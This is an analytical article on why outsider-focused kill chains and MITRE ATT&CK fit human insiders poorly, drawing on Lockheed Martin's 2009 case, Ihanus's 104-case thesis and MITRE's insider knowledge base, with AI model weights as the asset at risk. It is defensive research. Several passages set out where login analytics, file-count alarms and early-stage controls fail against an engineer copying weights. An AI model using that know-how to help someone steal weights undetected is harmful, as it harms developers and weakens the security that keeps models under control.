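# Insider threat technique catalogs and why intrusion kill chains fit insiders poorly

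## What are kill chains, technique catalogs and insiders, and how do controls follow from them?

An intrusion kill chain models a computer attack as a sequence of stages, each of which the attacker must complete. A technique catalog is a reference list of attackers' methods, drawn mostly from reports of real incidents. Security teams use both to choose controls, which are the technical, procedural or personnel measures that an organisation puts in place. The best-known chain and the best-known catalog were designed with outsiders in mind, people who start with no access and have to break in. An insider is a person who has, or had, authorised access to an organisation's assets and could use it to do harm.

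The difference matters a good deal to companies that develop AI. The files that hold their trained models are among their most valuable assets, and some staff have to open those files to do their jobs.

### Lockheed Martin's seven stages

The original intrusion kill chain comes from the American arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin. Hutchins, Cloppert and Amin (2011), in *Intelligence-Driven Computer Network Defense*, adapted it from US military targeting doctrine, in which forces find, fix, track, target, engage and assess an enemy. They wrote about "advanced persistent threats", well-resourced groups that spend years trying to steal economic, proprietary or national security information. In their account, an intruder must get a payload across a trusted boundary, establish a presence inside, and act from there, and the kill chain divides this process into seven stages.

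An attack on Lockheed Martin shows how they fit together. On 3 March 2009, the company's incident response team caught a suspicious email addressed to five employees.

1. Reconnaissance is the study and choice of targets. The attackers picked five people, all of whom had received similar malicious mail before, and took a genuine nomination form from the website of the American Institute of Aeronautics and Astronautics (AIAA).
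2. Weaponization joins an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a software flaw, to a program for remote control. The attackers built a PDF that contained the genuine form, an installer, and an exploit for a flaw in Adobe's Acrobat. Adobe had documented the flaw on 19 February and did not release a patch until 10 March.
3. Delivery brings the weapon to the target. The attackers sent the PDF from a Yahoo account, under the name of someone who really worked at the AIAA.
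4. Exploitation runs the attackers' code. Had a recipient opened the file, the exploit would have started the installer while the reader saw only the harmless form.
5. Installation gives the attackers a lasting foothold. The installer would have put a backdoor in the Internet Explorer folder, under a name resembling an updater's.
6. Command and control connects the foothold to its owners. The backdoor would have contacted the attackers' server through valid web requests, and from then on they could have worked inside the network by hand.
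7. Actions on objectives are whatever the attackers came for. Hutchins and colleagues mark this stage "N/A", because the defenders had stopped the attack. Typically the intruders would have collected files, encrypted them and sent them out.

The central claim of Hutchins and colleagues' paper follows from this structure. Because the attacker has to get through every stage, "just one mitigation disrupts the chain and the adversary". Lockheed Martin's current page, *Enhancing Cybersecurity with Cyber Kill Chain®*, still presents the model as a list of what adversaries "must complete".

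The best evidence in the paper is a later email from the same campaign. On 23 March the attackers sent a PowerPoint file that exploited a flaw unknown to both Microsoft and the defenders, so there was no patch, the usual defence at stage four. But the attackers had reused an internet address, installer and backdoor from an earlier attempt, and the defenders recognised them and blocked the email at delivery. This is a single campaign that one company chose to publish in support of its own method, so it shows how the method works but not how often. The claim also holds only for an attacker who has to pass through the stages, and an employee with access to the files can skip most of them.

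### The table of defensive actions

Hutchins and colleagues use the chain to plan defenses by making a table of its stages against six actions from US Defense Department doctrine: detect, deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive and destroy. At the exploitation stage, for example, intrusion detection software on the computer can detect an exploit, and a patch denies it. Data execution prevention, which stops a computer from running code in memory meant for data, disrupts an exploit that has already started. A team that fills in the table for its own network can see where it has no defenses and spend money on those gaps.

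The version below merges the last five verbs into one column.

| Stage | Tools that detect | Tools that deny, disrupt, degrade, deceive or destroy |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Web analytics | Firewall access list |
| Weaponization | Network intrusion detection | Network intrusion prevention |
| Delivery | Vigilant user | Proxy filter, in-line antivirus, queuing of mail |
| Exploitation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Patch, data execution prevention |
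| Installation | Intrusion detection on the computer | Confinement of programs to part of the file system, antivirus |
| Command and control | Network intrusion detection | Firewall access list, network intrusion prevention, tarpit (a deliberately slow connection), redirection of the attackers' web addresses |
| Actions on objectives | Audit log | Limits on network traffic, honeypot (a decoy system) |

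The paper gives priority to the rows for the earlier stages, calling it essential to move detection and mitigation to before the intruder has a foothold. It also recommends that analysts reconstruct the whole chain after every attempt, including the stages that a blocked attack never reached, because the next attempt may arrive by another route but carry the same backdoor.

### ATT&CK, a catalog without a fixed order

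MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains ATT&CK, a public catalog of attacker behaviour. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* traces the catalog to a 2013 research project on detecting intruders who were already inside a Windows network. That project started later in the attack than Hutchins and colleagues preferred, but the intruders were still outsiders who had broken in.

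The catalog has several levels. A tactic is the purpose of an action, such as obtaining passwords and other credentials. A technique is a way of achieving that purpose, such as dumping credentials from a computer, and a sub-technique is a more specific version, such as dumping them from one protected store in Windows. A procedure is what a particular attacker did in a particular case. MITRE also lists mitigations for the techniques. *Definitions*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre that MITRE runs, describes a mitigation as a security concept and class of technologies that can prevent a technique from succeeding.

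The current version is version 20, dated 13 October 2026. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for that month lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques, 479 sub-techniques and 44 mitigations in the Enterprise part, which covers company networks and cloud services. Mobile devices and industrial control systems have their own parts. The Enterprise tactics are reconnaissance, resource development, initial access, execution, persistence, privilege escalation, stealth, defense impairment, credential access, discovery, lateral movement, collection, command and control, exfiltration and impact. Older guides list 14 tactics because they predate the April 2026 release, in which MITRE split "defense evasion" into stealth (hiding) and defense impairment (breaking the security tools), according to its *Updates* (2026) for that release.

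According to MITRE, ATT&CK's tactics are unordered and a single intrusion need not include all of them, although people often read the list as a timeline. An attack therefore doesn't have to begin with initial access, and ATT&CK can describe one that consists only of collection and exfiltration.

MITRE has also rebuilt the detection part of its catalog. Older descriptions use the term "data sources" for the kinds of log or sensor in which a technique might show up. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) for October replaced these with detection strategies and analytics, and MITRE keeps the old page for reference only. MITRE ties each detection strategy to one technique and typically gives it one to three analytics, each describing the pattern of events to look for on one platform. It kept the smaller units called data components, such as "file access". The change is useful for monitoring authorised users,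 because a sequence of events may be more informative than a single file access, which means little on its own.

ATT&CK's contents depend on what victims and investigators publish. MITRE says its main source is public threat intelligence and incident reporting, with some published research on new methods. A technique's inclusion is therefore good evidence that attackers use it, but its absence is only weak evidence that they don't, especially for incidents that companies prefer to settle quietly.

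### From a stage to a control

Control derivation is reasoning from a model of the attacker to the list of controls an organisation needs. The delivery stage of the 2009 attack is a small example. The nearest ATT&CK tactic is initial access. Under that tactic, MITRE's *Phishing* (2020) describes sub-technique T1566.001, spearphishing attachment, in which an attacker emails a specific person or company a file containing malware. MITRE lists seven mitigations, including M1021. For this sub-technique, MITRE's *Restrict Web-Based Content* (2019) recommends blocking attachment types that nobody needs to send. That recommendation describes a class of measures, and the control is the specific rule an administrator writes into the company's mail gateway to reject every message that carries a .scr, .exe, .pif or .cpl file.

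The derivation is sound, but the resulting control would have let the 2009 email through because its attachment was a PDF, which an engineering company can hardly refuse to accept. Checking that a message comes from the domain it claims, another of the seven mitigations, would probably have failed too, because the attackers wrote from a real Yahoo account. Scanning the attachment for malicious content or training staff to distrust such mail would have had a better chance. A catalog lists candidate controls, and defenders still have to check each one against the attack in question.

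The same steps work at the end of an attack. MITRE's *Exfiltration Over Physical Medium* (2020) covers copying data to a USB device (T1052.001), which falls under the tactic of exfiltration, or moving data out of the organisation's control. One mitigation is to limit the use of such devices (M1034), and a control that follows from it is to switch off USB storage on every workstation that can reach the sensitive files. This works against both an outsider's malware and an employee with a memory stick, although all seven of MITRE's observed examples are malware or outside hacking groups.

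### Who counts as an insider

The standard definition of an insider comes from CERT, a security group at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute that has studied insider threats since 2001 and keeps a collection of over 3,000 cases. The seventh edition of CERT's *Common Sense Guide to Managing Insider Risk* (Gardner, Horneman and colleagues, 2021) defines an insider as an individual "who has or had authorized access to an organization's critical assets". The word "had" extends the definition to former employees. The definition doesn't require wrongdoing, so a trusted engineer is an insider from the first day of access.

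Gardner and colleagues define an insider threat as the potential for an insider to harm the organisation through their access, "either maliciously or unintentionally". Their main scenarios include theft of intellectual property, sabotage, fraud, espionage, workplace violence and accidents. Copying an AI model would count as theft of intellectual property, or as espionage if the copy went to a foreign state.

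Deliberate insiders can be self-motivated, recruited or planted. A self-motivated insider decides alone, perhaps for money, out of a grievance, or to bring something useful to the next employer. A recruited insider took the job honestly, but a foreign state, a competitor or a criminal group later paid, persuaded or threatened them into helping. A planted insider applied for the job to steal. These differences matter most for controls that act early. A background check may expose a planted insider, but it is very unlikely to expose someone whom a recruiter first contacts three years after they were hired. The differences matter much less once an insider starts copying data, because all three types use valid accounts with ordinary permissions.

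An outsider with stolen credentials also uses a valid account, so the logs may look identical to an insider's. But the outsider isn't authorised to use the account, which gives defenders ways to stop or detect them. A physical security key can stop an outsider who has only the password, and the account's owner can report a login they didn't make, but neither measure helps when the owner is the attacker.

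Careless employees have access but mean no harm. If one of the five recipients in 2009 had opened the PDF, that person would have been an unintentional insider under CERT's broad definition. Training and clear warnings are reasonable remedies for carelessness, but they do little to stop someone who knows the rule and has decided to break it. From here on, "insider" means a person who acts deliberately, whether self-motivated, recruited or planted.

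### Model weights and the staff who handle them

Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained AI model. During training, a program adjusts them repeatedly to improve the model's outputs. The trained model computes each answer by combining its input with these numbers. The weights are stored in ordinary files, and anyone who copies the files and has suitable hardware can run the model without paying for the training and without the developer's restrictions on use. The developer cannot recall the copy. The size of the files offers limited protection, because a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a portable drive.

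Most employees can use a model without having a copy of its weights. Like customers, they send text through an interface and get text back while the weights stay on the server. But researchers who train or fine-tune a model need to load its weights and save new versions, and the engineers who run it for customers need to copy the weights onto servers and convert them into formats that run faster.

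Other staff may have access even if they have no interest in the model. Administrators of storage and computing clusters can often read whatever is on the machines they look after. Security staff who manage encryption keys and permissions may be able to grant themselves access, and data-centre technicians handle the physical drives. Each of these jobs can give the person doing it an access path, which is a way to read, copy or move the weights using the job's permissions. The company can partly choose how many people have one. For example, a researcher who only measures how a model behaves may never need the files.

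## Which stages of an intrusion do insiders skip?

An engineer who fine-tunes a model already has access to its weights. An engineer who decides to steal them can skip most of Lockheed Martin's seven stages. The table compares the engineer with an outsider who wants the same files.

| Stage | What the outsider must do | What the engineer does instead | Trace the engineer leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
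| Reconnaissance | Study the company's staff and systems from outside | Relies on knowledge from the job, perhaps reads internal documents | Searches and page views that resemble ordinary work |
| Weaponization | Build a file that carries malicious code | Nothing, or buys a portable drive | Usually none on company systems |
| Delivery | Get the file past the company's filters | Nothing, since the company supplied the laptop and the account | Records of hiring and account creation |
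| Exploitation | Run the code through a software flaw or by tricking a user | Logs in | A successful login |
| Installation | Plant a backdoor in order to return | Nothing, since the account works until the company closes it | None |
| Command and control | Open a channel to the infected machine | Sits at the keyboard or uses the company's own remote access | An ordinary session |
| Actions on objectives | Find the weights, gather them and send them out | Copies the weights to a place the company doesn't control | File reads, large transfers, the connection of a drive |

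The company does the work of the five middle stages when it hires the engineer, hands over a laptop and opens an account. The seventh stage remains, and it can involve several steps. A person who wants the weights may have to find the right version, gather its files in one place (called staging) and then move them out. An engineer who opens the files every day doesn't need to search for them, and one who copies straight from storage to a portable drive doesn't need to stage them.

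The missing stages can also mislead an investigation. If a team finds its company's model weights on an outside server and tries to reconstruct the whole chain, as Hutchins and colleagues recommend, it may spend days looking for a malicious email that nobody sent. The results may also be of little use against another attempt, since an employee may copy the files once and resign.

Hutchins and colleagues cite two 2009 papers that had already divided insiders' acts into phases. One is by Duran and colleagues, and the other is by Willison and Siponen, who started from crime prevention and matched controls to the phases of a crime.

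### Valid accounts

ATT&CK lists the use of a real account as technique T1078, "valid accounts". MITRE D3FEND's *Valid Accounts*, a page in MITRE's companion catalog of defences, defines it as obtaining and abusing the credentials of existing accounts for initial access, persistence, privilege escalation or defense evasion. An outsider with one working password may be able to get in, stay in, use the owner's permissions and pass for the owner. An employer gives a new engineer continuing access, permissions and a legitimate identity on the first day.

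When an outsider uses a valid account, an earlier theft or trick has succeeded, so defenders have good reason to look for it. MITRE ATT&CK's *Valid Accounts* (2020), which covers accounts in a company's central directory, includes attackers who used privileged accounts to enter a virtual private network, and then further parts of the network, during data-wiping attacks in Poland in 2025. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *T1078 Valid Accounts* notes that the original user may not be present to notice odd activity.

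MITRE ATT&CK's *Detection of Valid Account Abuse Across Platforms* (2025) gives five analytics for the technique. On Windows, defenders can flag logins outside set hours, from unexpected places or of an unusual type. On Linux, they can count how many machines an account logs in to within a set time, and flag password logins where users normally use a cryptographic key. In a company's login service, they can look for two logins from places too far apart for one traveller, or repeated failures of the second authentication step. The remaining analytics cover remote logins on Apple computers and service accounts used from an unexpected machine in a computing cluster.

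All five depend on a difference between this login and the account's expected use. There is no such difference when an engineer logs in from the office at eleven in the morning with the usual key and opens weights they open every week. Stricter thresholds wouldn't help much, because they would mostly flag people who work late or travel.

### How fewer stages change the odds

A simple model illustrates how much the missing stages matter. Suppose an attacker must pass *n* stages, and the defender has the same independent chance *p* of stopping the attack at each. The attacker then succeeds with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*.

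Suppose the defender has a separate 30% chance of stopping an intruder at each stage, a figure chosen only for illustration. An outsider who faces all seven stages succeeds 0.7^7 of the time, or about 8%. An insider who faces only the last stage succeeds 70% of the time. An insider who has to search for the data, stage it and exfiltrate it faces three chances of being stopped and succeeds 0.7^3 of the time, or about 34%.

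To bring the three-stage insider back down to 8%, the defender must raise *p* to about 57%, where (1 − *p*)^3 equals 0.7^7. Against an insider who faces a single stage, the defender needs 92%. Seven mediocre controls can therefore work fairly well against an outsider, but the company needs one or two very good ones against its own engineer. Moving detection to the early stages, as Hutchins and colleagues advise, doesn't help here because the engineer never passes through them.

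The model assumes that the stages are independent, and they probably aren't. Someone skilled enough to get past the mail filter is also more likely to get past the antivirus software. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and face a 10% chance of being stopped at each stage, while the other half are unskilled and face a 50% chance. The average chance of being stopped at a single stage is still 30%, but outsiders now get through all seven stages 24% of the time, because the skilled attackers succeed almost half the time. Shared weaknesses in the defence have a similar effect. If one administrator can switch off every log, seven chances of detection may amount to one. Dependence can also help the defender, as it did when Lockheed Martin recognised a reused backdoor and blocked the email that carried it.

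The stages also differ in how visible they are to defenders. Engel (2014), in *Deconstructing The Cyber Kill Chain*, objected that the first three happen out of sight, where security staff cannot directly influence them. He had founded a company that sold software for spotting intruders already inside a network, so he had a commercial interest in the later stages. He also overstated his objection when he applied it to delivery, the stage at which Lockheed Martin blocked that email. But he is right about weaponization, which happens on the attacker's own computer. If the defender has no chance of stopping an intrusion in the first three stages and a 30% chance in each of the other four, outsiders again succeed 24% of the time.

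| Chance of stopping the attack | Outsider, seven stages | Insider, three stages | Insider, one stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% at every stage, independent | 8% | 34% | 70% |
| 10% at every stage for half the attackers, 50% for the other half | 24% | 43% | 70% |
| None at the outsider's first three stages, 30% elsewhere | 24% | 34% | 70% |
| Both of the changes above | 36% | 43% | 70% |
| 30% against outsiders, 10% against insiders | 8% | 73% | 90% |

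With both corrections, an insider who faces three stages does only slightly better than an outsider. By contrast, the last row allows for the likelihood that permitted actions are harder to recognise as an attack. If they are, the original calculation overstates the difficulty of the insider's task.

An insider may also need less time, which gives defenders fewer chances to detect the theft. Engel observes that the first six stages pass quickly, while the seventh can take months and thousands of small steps. If an outsider spends twelve weeks in the seventh stage and runs a 5% risk of discovery each week, the total risk for that stage is 46%. An engineer who already has access to the files may need only an afternoon, since two terabytes take about four and a half hours to copy over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

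### Ihanus's study of 104 cases

These calculations assume that insiders skip the early stages. In a Finnish master's thesis at the University of Jyväskylä, *Sisäpiiriuhkan hyökkäysketju* ("The insider threat kill chain"), Ihanus (2023) checked this assumption against real cases. He collected 128 public case descriptions, including 65 from a training centre of the US Defense Department, 38 from a book by CERT and 23 from the US Justice Department. He dropped 24 that had no information-security element or looked accidental, which left 104.

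Ihanus compared the cases with five models: Lockheed Martin's chain, two attempts to improve on it, ATT&CK, and a matrix of insiders' methods from the research company G-Research.

Bryant and Saiedian published the Bryant Kill Chain in 2017 for analysts who reconstruct attacks from logs. Its seven stages are reconnaissance, delivery, installation, privilege escalation (gaining wider permissions), lateral movement (breaking into further machines), actions on objectives and exfiltration. They left out weaponization because a defender cannot detect it, and covered activity inside the network in more detail.

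Paul Pols introduced the Unified Kill Chain in the same year. Microsoft describes it as an 18-stage combination of Lockheed Martin's chain and ATT&CK that Pols developed with the security company Fox-IT and Leiden University. Packt's *The Unified Kill Chain* groups the stages into initial foothold, network propagation and action on objectives. In 2022 Pols redrew the groups as three loops, called In, Through and Out, because attackers often repeat steps. According to Ihanus, Pols built the model from accounts of advanced persistent threats and from simulated attacks on real organisations, so his evidence was also mainly about outsiders.

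Ihanus combined the 18 stages of the Unified Kill Chain with initial access from ATT&CK and two stages from G-Research's matrix. He added a stage of his own, the handover of stolen information to a third party, after noticing that the authorities caught some thieves on their way to deliver data they had already taken. He then marked which of the 22 stages occurred in each case. The table shows his total for each stage and the models he judged to lack it.

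| Stage | Cases | Models without it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment or tipping point | 104 | Lockheed, Bryant, Unified, ATT&CK |
| Exfiltration | 71 | Lockheed |
| Collection | 69 | Lockheed, Bryant |
| Handover to a third party | 47 | All five |
| Impact (sabotage or tampering) | 33 | None |
| Aftermath (changed behaviour after the act) | 32 | Lockheed, Bryant, Unified, ATT&CK |
| Social engineering (manipulating people) | 11 | Lockheed, Bryant, ATT&CK, G-Research |
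| Defense evasion | 10 | Lockheed, Bryant |
| Execution of the attacker's code | 7 | Lockheed, Bryant, G-Research |
| Credential access | 6 | Lockheed, Bryant, G-Research |
| Delivery | 5 | ATT&CK, G-Research |
| Discovery (searching inside the organisation) | 5 | Lockheed, Bryant |
| Resource development, including weaponization | 4 | Bryant |
| Persistence | 2 | G-Research |
| Exploitation | 1 | Bryant, ATT&CK, G-Research |
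| Privilege escalation | 1 | Lockheed, G-Research |
| External reconnaissance, initial access, command and control, pivoting, lateral movement, objectives | 0 | Not scored as missing |

Lockheed Martin's and Bryant's kill chains each lack 11 of the observed stages, G-Research's matrix lacks eight, ATT&CK lacks six and the Unified Kill Chain lacks three. Ihanus's text gives the number of observed stages as 17, but his table marks 16, which matches his totals.

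Ihanus's case 14 is a typical theft. An employee returned from a sabbatical to a different role and downloaded trade secrets from the company's network. The employee then persuaded the IT administrators to grant wider access, downloaded more, gave some of the data to a competitor and stored some on outside systems. When the company began an internal investigation, the employee resigned and used the stolen data to start a business with a colleague. Ihanus finds seven stages in the case: a tipping point, social engineering, discovery, collection, exfiltration, handover and aftermath. By his scoring, Lockheed Martin's chain has none of them, Bryant's has one, ATT&CK has three, the Unified Kill Chain has four and G-Research's matrix has five.

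That scoring understates what Lockheed Martin's chain covers. Hutchins and colleagues explicitly put collection and extraction in their last stage, and if Ihanus had given them credit for both, their chain would lack nine stages. Similarly, Ihanus acknowledges that ATT&CK covers delivery and exploitation under other headings. The method favors models with many narrow stages over models with a few broad ones, even if both cover the same events.

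A single occurrence is also enough for a stage to count as present. Five of Lockheed Martin's seven stages therefore appear among the insiders, although four of them are rare, with four cases of weaponization, five of delivery, two of installation and one of exploitation. Weighting each missing stage by its number of cases changes the ranking. The three stages missing from the Unified Kill Chain occur 183 times in total, and the eight missing from G-Research's matrix only 80 times. The difference comes from the tipping point, which Ihanus found in every case, as expected, since he had removed the people who meant no harm. Without the tipping point, the totals are 79 and 80.

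The zeros also call for some caution, because "no case" means only that Ihanus assigned no case to the stage. In case 124, a former employee used a subsidiary's network to get into several of the parent company's systems, which looks a lot like lateral movement. In case 31, a dismissed employee went home to another country and hacked the old employer from there. Ihanus remarks that this resembles an outsider's attack, yet he didn't mark initial access. His summary totals also differ slightly from the case list in his appendix, which has 13 cases of social engineering and 14 of defense evasion, while the summary has 11 and 10.

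A larger problem is that the descriptions are short, come mostly from the United States and contain only what the publishers chose to release. In several cases the supposed foreign buyer was an undercover officer. Insiders with better technical methods may never have been caught. Still, a very large number of details would have to be unreported to overturn the main pattern, in which 71 insiders took information out and only one exploited a software flaw.

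### The chain Ihanus proposes

Ihanus arranged the 16 stages he observed into a new chain. It begins with recruitment or a tipping point, such as a dismissal or an offer of money. In the preparation phase, the insider searches for and collects data and, less often, takes technical steps such as stealing passwords. In the action phase, the insider either steals material and hands it over, or damages the organisation's systems. The chain ends with the aftermath, such as unexplained travel or spending, though an insider may repeat the earlier phases. Defense evasion occurs throughout, as Reidy had observed in a 2013 conference talk.

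Ihanus reports that this model covers insider cases more completely than the other five. That result was nearly guaranteed on his 104 cases, because he included every stage that he had found in them. The model also fitted one further case, in which a foreign state bribed an administrator at a social media company to look up users' private data, but one extra case is weak support. Ihanus justifies the two branches by saying that theft and damage never occurred together, but his own list has two cases with both. In case 102, an employee copied trade secrets, deleted the company's versions and backups, and offered to repair the damage for a fee.

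Investigators can reasonably use the new chain as a checklist to ask how an insider was recruited and where the data went. Defenders can't count on stopping an attack by blocking any one stage, as Lockheed Martin claimed they could with the original chain. Ihanus expects hardly any insider to go through every stage, so blocking an optional one may achieve nothing.

### What insiders still have to do

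Insiders do some of the same work as outsiders, which can help defenders detect them. Many have to search for the information they want. In Ihanus's case 19, an employee looked up classified material outside their own duties because journalists had asked for it. Ihanus counts five cases of discovery, which is probably far too low, because all 69 people who collected information must have located it first. Stolte (2018), in *Reactive or Proactive?*, agrees that security teams have to skip stages when they apply the original chain to insiders, but describes a persistent type who tries to log in to systems that neither they nor their team normally use. He offers no case data and co-founded a company that sells risk analytics, so I treat his account as a practitioner's impression. Such searching would expose an office worker looking for model weights much more readily than an engineer who fine-tunes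 them.

Some insiders also need more access than their job provides. Ihanus found only one case of privilege escalation, but that is partly because he classed persuasion as social engineering. The employee in case 14 got wider permissions by asking for them. The one in case 119 talked a manager into granting extra rights and could then both place and approve orders. Both insiders crossed a boundary the company had set without breaking through any technical control, and both needed a colleague's help to do it. Requiring a written reason and a second approval for each new permission might stop this, whereas patching software would not.

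Other insiders use a colleague's account. In case 38, an employee installed software that recorded keystrokes and used the captured passwords to look through other people's private files. MITRE's analytics for valid accounts are more promising here, since the insider may log in from a machine the account's owner doesn't normally use or at a time when the owner is elsewhere.

An insider may also carry out just one stage for someone else. In case 116, an outside accomplice emailed malware to employees who were part of the plan, and one of them deliberately opened it. The attack went through the delivery and exploitation stages much as Lockheed Martin's chain describes, but training staff to distrust attachments would not have stopped it.

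The arithmetic above doesn't count against ATT&CK, because its tactics have no fixed order for an insider to cut short. ATT&CK can fairly be criticized for its contents, since by Ihanus's count it has no place for recruitment, handover or aftermath, which happen largely outside the computer systems it describes. Microsoft acknowledges that outsiders don't always follow the full kill chain either. An outsider who buys a working password, for example, may not need a malicious file or a backdoor. The difference between insiders and outsiders is therefore a matter of degree, and it is greatest for staff who already use the files in their normal work.

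A person can take some information without copying it. In Ihanus's case 81, a former employee moved abroad, accepted money from a foreign intelligence service and wrote down classified information from memory. Nobody can memorize a trillion model weights, so a person who wants all of them has to get a copy out of the company's control or carry off the drive that holds them.

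## What does MITRE's insider knowledge base record?

Ihanus had to work from short public descriptions of insider cases, whereas MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense asked companies to report cases from their own files. It used these reports to build the Insider Threat TTP (tactics, techniques and procedures) Knowledge Base, a public list of the ATT&CK techniques that insiders have used. The Center released version 1 in February 2022 and version 2 in March 2024, according to the Center's *2024 Impact Report* and CrowdStrike (2022), a security company that took part.

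### Who reported the cases

Most participants were banks, technology companies and security vendors. *MITRE partners build insider threat knowledge base*, a press report on version 1, names Citigroup, Microsoft, CrowdStrike, Verizon and JPMorgan Chase. Next DLP (2024), which sells data loss prevention software, lists itself, CrowdStrike, the hospital company HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase, Lloyds Banking Group, Microsoft and Verizon Business as the partners for version 2.

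It is unclear how many cases each of them supplied. Jon Baker of the Center credited CrowdStrike with "a significant amount of the data" behind version 1. Some of that data came from CrowdStrike's incident response teams, who see the cases where a client has called in outside help. CrowdStrike and Next DLP also sell products for catching insiders, so they have a commercial interest in the subject and probably in its being seen as important.

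Contributors to the Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Knowledge Base* enter each case through a secure website, which removes the organisation's identity. They are asked for a summary, the techniques in the order the insider used them, the times, the logs in which each technique appeared, and some facts about the person and the job. Suneel Sundar of MITRE told Healthcare IT News, in *Get a handle on insider threats with industry intel*, that contributors share "the bare minimum that will allow us to do analysis". Few companies would report anything without these protections, but the protections also prevent anyone outside the project from checking how a contributor labelled a case.

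The Center publishes the list of techniques, a chart of how often they occur and some general findings. Its data page and code repository don't include the number of cases it analyzed.

There has been no version 3. In 2026 the Center for Threat-Informed Defense still listed the *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base* among its published projects and was asking for more cases, but it had archived the *Insider Threat TTP Knowledge Base V1*. Parts of version 2 are now out of date. For instance, its detection advice refers to ATT&CK's old data sources, which MITRE replaced in October 2025.

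### Only what insiders did

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense adds a technique to the knowledge base only if it appears in a documented case. Its *Introduction* separates what insiders did from what they would or could do, and criticises earlier research for dwelling on the last two. It also warns against planning around famous cases, such as those of Chelsea Manning, who gave US military and diplomatic files to WikiLeaks; Edward Snowden, who leaked documents from the National Security Agency; and Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who spied for Moscow. The Center calls such cases "one-in-a-million" and wants defenders to prepare for probable threats before possible ones.

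The knowledge base leaves out motive and anything an insider did after leaving the computer systems. The Center explains that different departments define insiders differently, and that it wanted techniques any security operations center (the team that watches an organisation's systems for attacks) could use. As a result, a reader can't tell whether an engineer copied files for a new employer or for a foreign intelligence service. The knowledge base also omits the handover to a third party, which Ihanus found in 47 of his 104 cases.

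Version 1 also excluded physical acts, such as workplace violence or smuggling documents out under one's clothes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense widened the scope in version 2 after finding interesting non-technical behaviour in the case files. Its *Case Analysis* groups most of this behaviour under ATT&CK's technique for financial theft, T1657. The group includes avoiding cameras, poor control of keys, collusion between colleagues and the theft of cash or machines. It also includes employees giving a customer the wrong amount of money by mistake.

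The physical acts matter to an AI developer. ATT&CK covers an engineer copying weights to a USB drive, but not a data-centre technician walking out with the server's own drive. Classifying that as financial theft gives the developer very little help.

### Theft and fraud

Most of the cases are either exfiltration or fraud. In the Center's typical exfiltration case, the insider opens a shared repository such as OneDrive or SharePoint and downloads many files, often 500 or more. The insider then gathers them on a work computer or packs them into an archive before taking them out of the organization. USB devices are the most common exfiltration channel. They are small, and people carry them so often that they attract little notice. According to CrowdStrike, Version 1 also named email and cloud storage as common channels.

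Staging gives defenders some time to notice the downloads before the data leaves. Sundar describes a user who downloads repeatedly over hours or days, makes a package and sends it "in one lump". Spotting the downloads would be harder with model weights, because developers usually save a large model as a modest number of very big files. An alarm set to 500 files might never go off. An alarm on volume would, but it would also go off when the same engineers move terabytes of weights for their work.

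Version 2 added most of the fraud cases, when more financial institutions took part. Using permissions they already had, insiders looked up a customer in the company's database and then changed the account's data, sent refunds to accounts they controlled, or opened loans for customers who weren't present. Some changed the email address or phone number on an account to keep the customer from noticing. When insiders were paid immediately, each payment was under $250, and most of those insiders committed fraud several times.

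By the Center's count, the cases in version 1 covered 16% of ATT&CK's techniques, and version 2 raised this to 22%. *What's Next from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense* (Sundar, 2024) gives the total for version 2 as 47 techniques and 29 sub-techniques. Those totals match the row counts in the mitigations table of the Center's *Identifying and Mitigating Threats*, but the table repeats some entries. "Valid accounts", for example, has three rows, probably because ATT&CK files it under several tactics. Without the repeats, the table lists 43 techniques and 27 sub-techniques.

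The rise to 22% is weak evidence that insiders' methods are changing. A technique seems to stay on the list once someone has reported it, so the share can hardly fall as more companies join. Adding banks would also explain the new entries, such as account manipulation and financial theft.

### How often each technique occurs

The Center calls a technique "frequent" if it occurred in more than 16% of cases, "moderate" if it occurred in 6–15%, and "infrequent" if it occurred in less than 5%. These bands don't cover a technique that occurred in 5%, 5.5%, 15.5% or 16% of cases. The wording is probably loose, but a reader can't tell which band the Center put such techniques in.

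The width of the top band is a bigger problem, because it would include both a technique found in one case out of five and one found in nine out of ten. A company deciding whether to spend its money on securing USB devices or email would want to know which is more common in insider cases.

The bands also give little information about the number of cases in the collection. If at least one technique is truly in the lowest band, there must be more than 20 cases, because one case out of 20 is already 5%. There could be 21 or several thousand. The number affects how much can be concluded when a technique is missing from the collection. If the cases were a random sample and none of them contained a certain technique, that technique could still occur in up to 13% of all insider incidents with 21 cases, but only up to 1% with 300, at 95% confidence.

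### Did any insider gain wider permissions?

The Center is inconsistent about whether insiders escalated their privileges. It writes, "We did not observe any privilege escalation in the case data," but on the same page it says privilege escalation was "rarely identified" in fraud cases, which implies that it was identified in some. A true absence would be useful to defenders, because it would mean that insiders do their damage with the access the company gave them.

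The project's own list is harder to reconcile with the claim. It includes T1548, the abuse of mechanisms that control elevated permissions, such as bypassing the Windows prompt for administrator approval. ATT&CK classifies this as privilege escalation, and since the list is supposed to contain only what insiders did, at least one contributor must have reported it.

The order of the list suggests an explanation. The first 54 rows run through ATT&CK's tactics from reconnaissance to impact, and the remaining 22 start again at reconnaissance. The press report on version 1 gives its total as 54 techniques, so the last 22 rows are probably version 2's additions. T1548 is among the first 54, so the Center may have meant that it saw no privilege escalation in the newer cases, although it presents the analysis as covering both versions. Or it may have filed T1548 under avoiding detection, its other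 category in ATT&CK at the time.

Either way, "rare" is a safer reading than "none", and it agrees with the single case Ihanus found. If an insider got wider access by persuading a colleague, as some of the insiders Ihanus studied did, the contributors to the knowledge base might well have recorded that access as ordinary.

T1595, active scanning, is another odd entry. In ATT&CK it means probing a victim's network from outside before an attack, which an employee has little reason to do. A former employee might, or a contributor may have mislabeled a scan inside the network, although ATT&CK has a separate technique for that (T1046), which is also on the list. Other entries include breaking into a second machine through a software flaw, taking passwords from a password manager, disabling security tools and clearing Windows event logs. CrowdStrike says that version 1 found insiders' methods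 to be routinely unsophisticated. That may be true of the typical insider, but a few of those on record had technical skill.

### Observable human indicators

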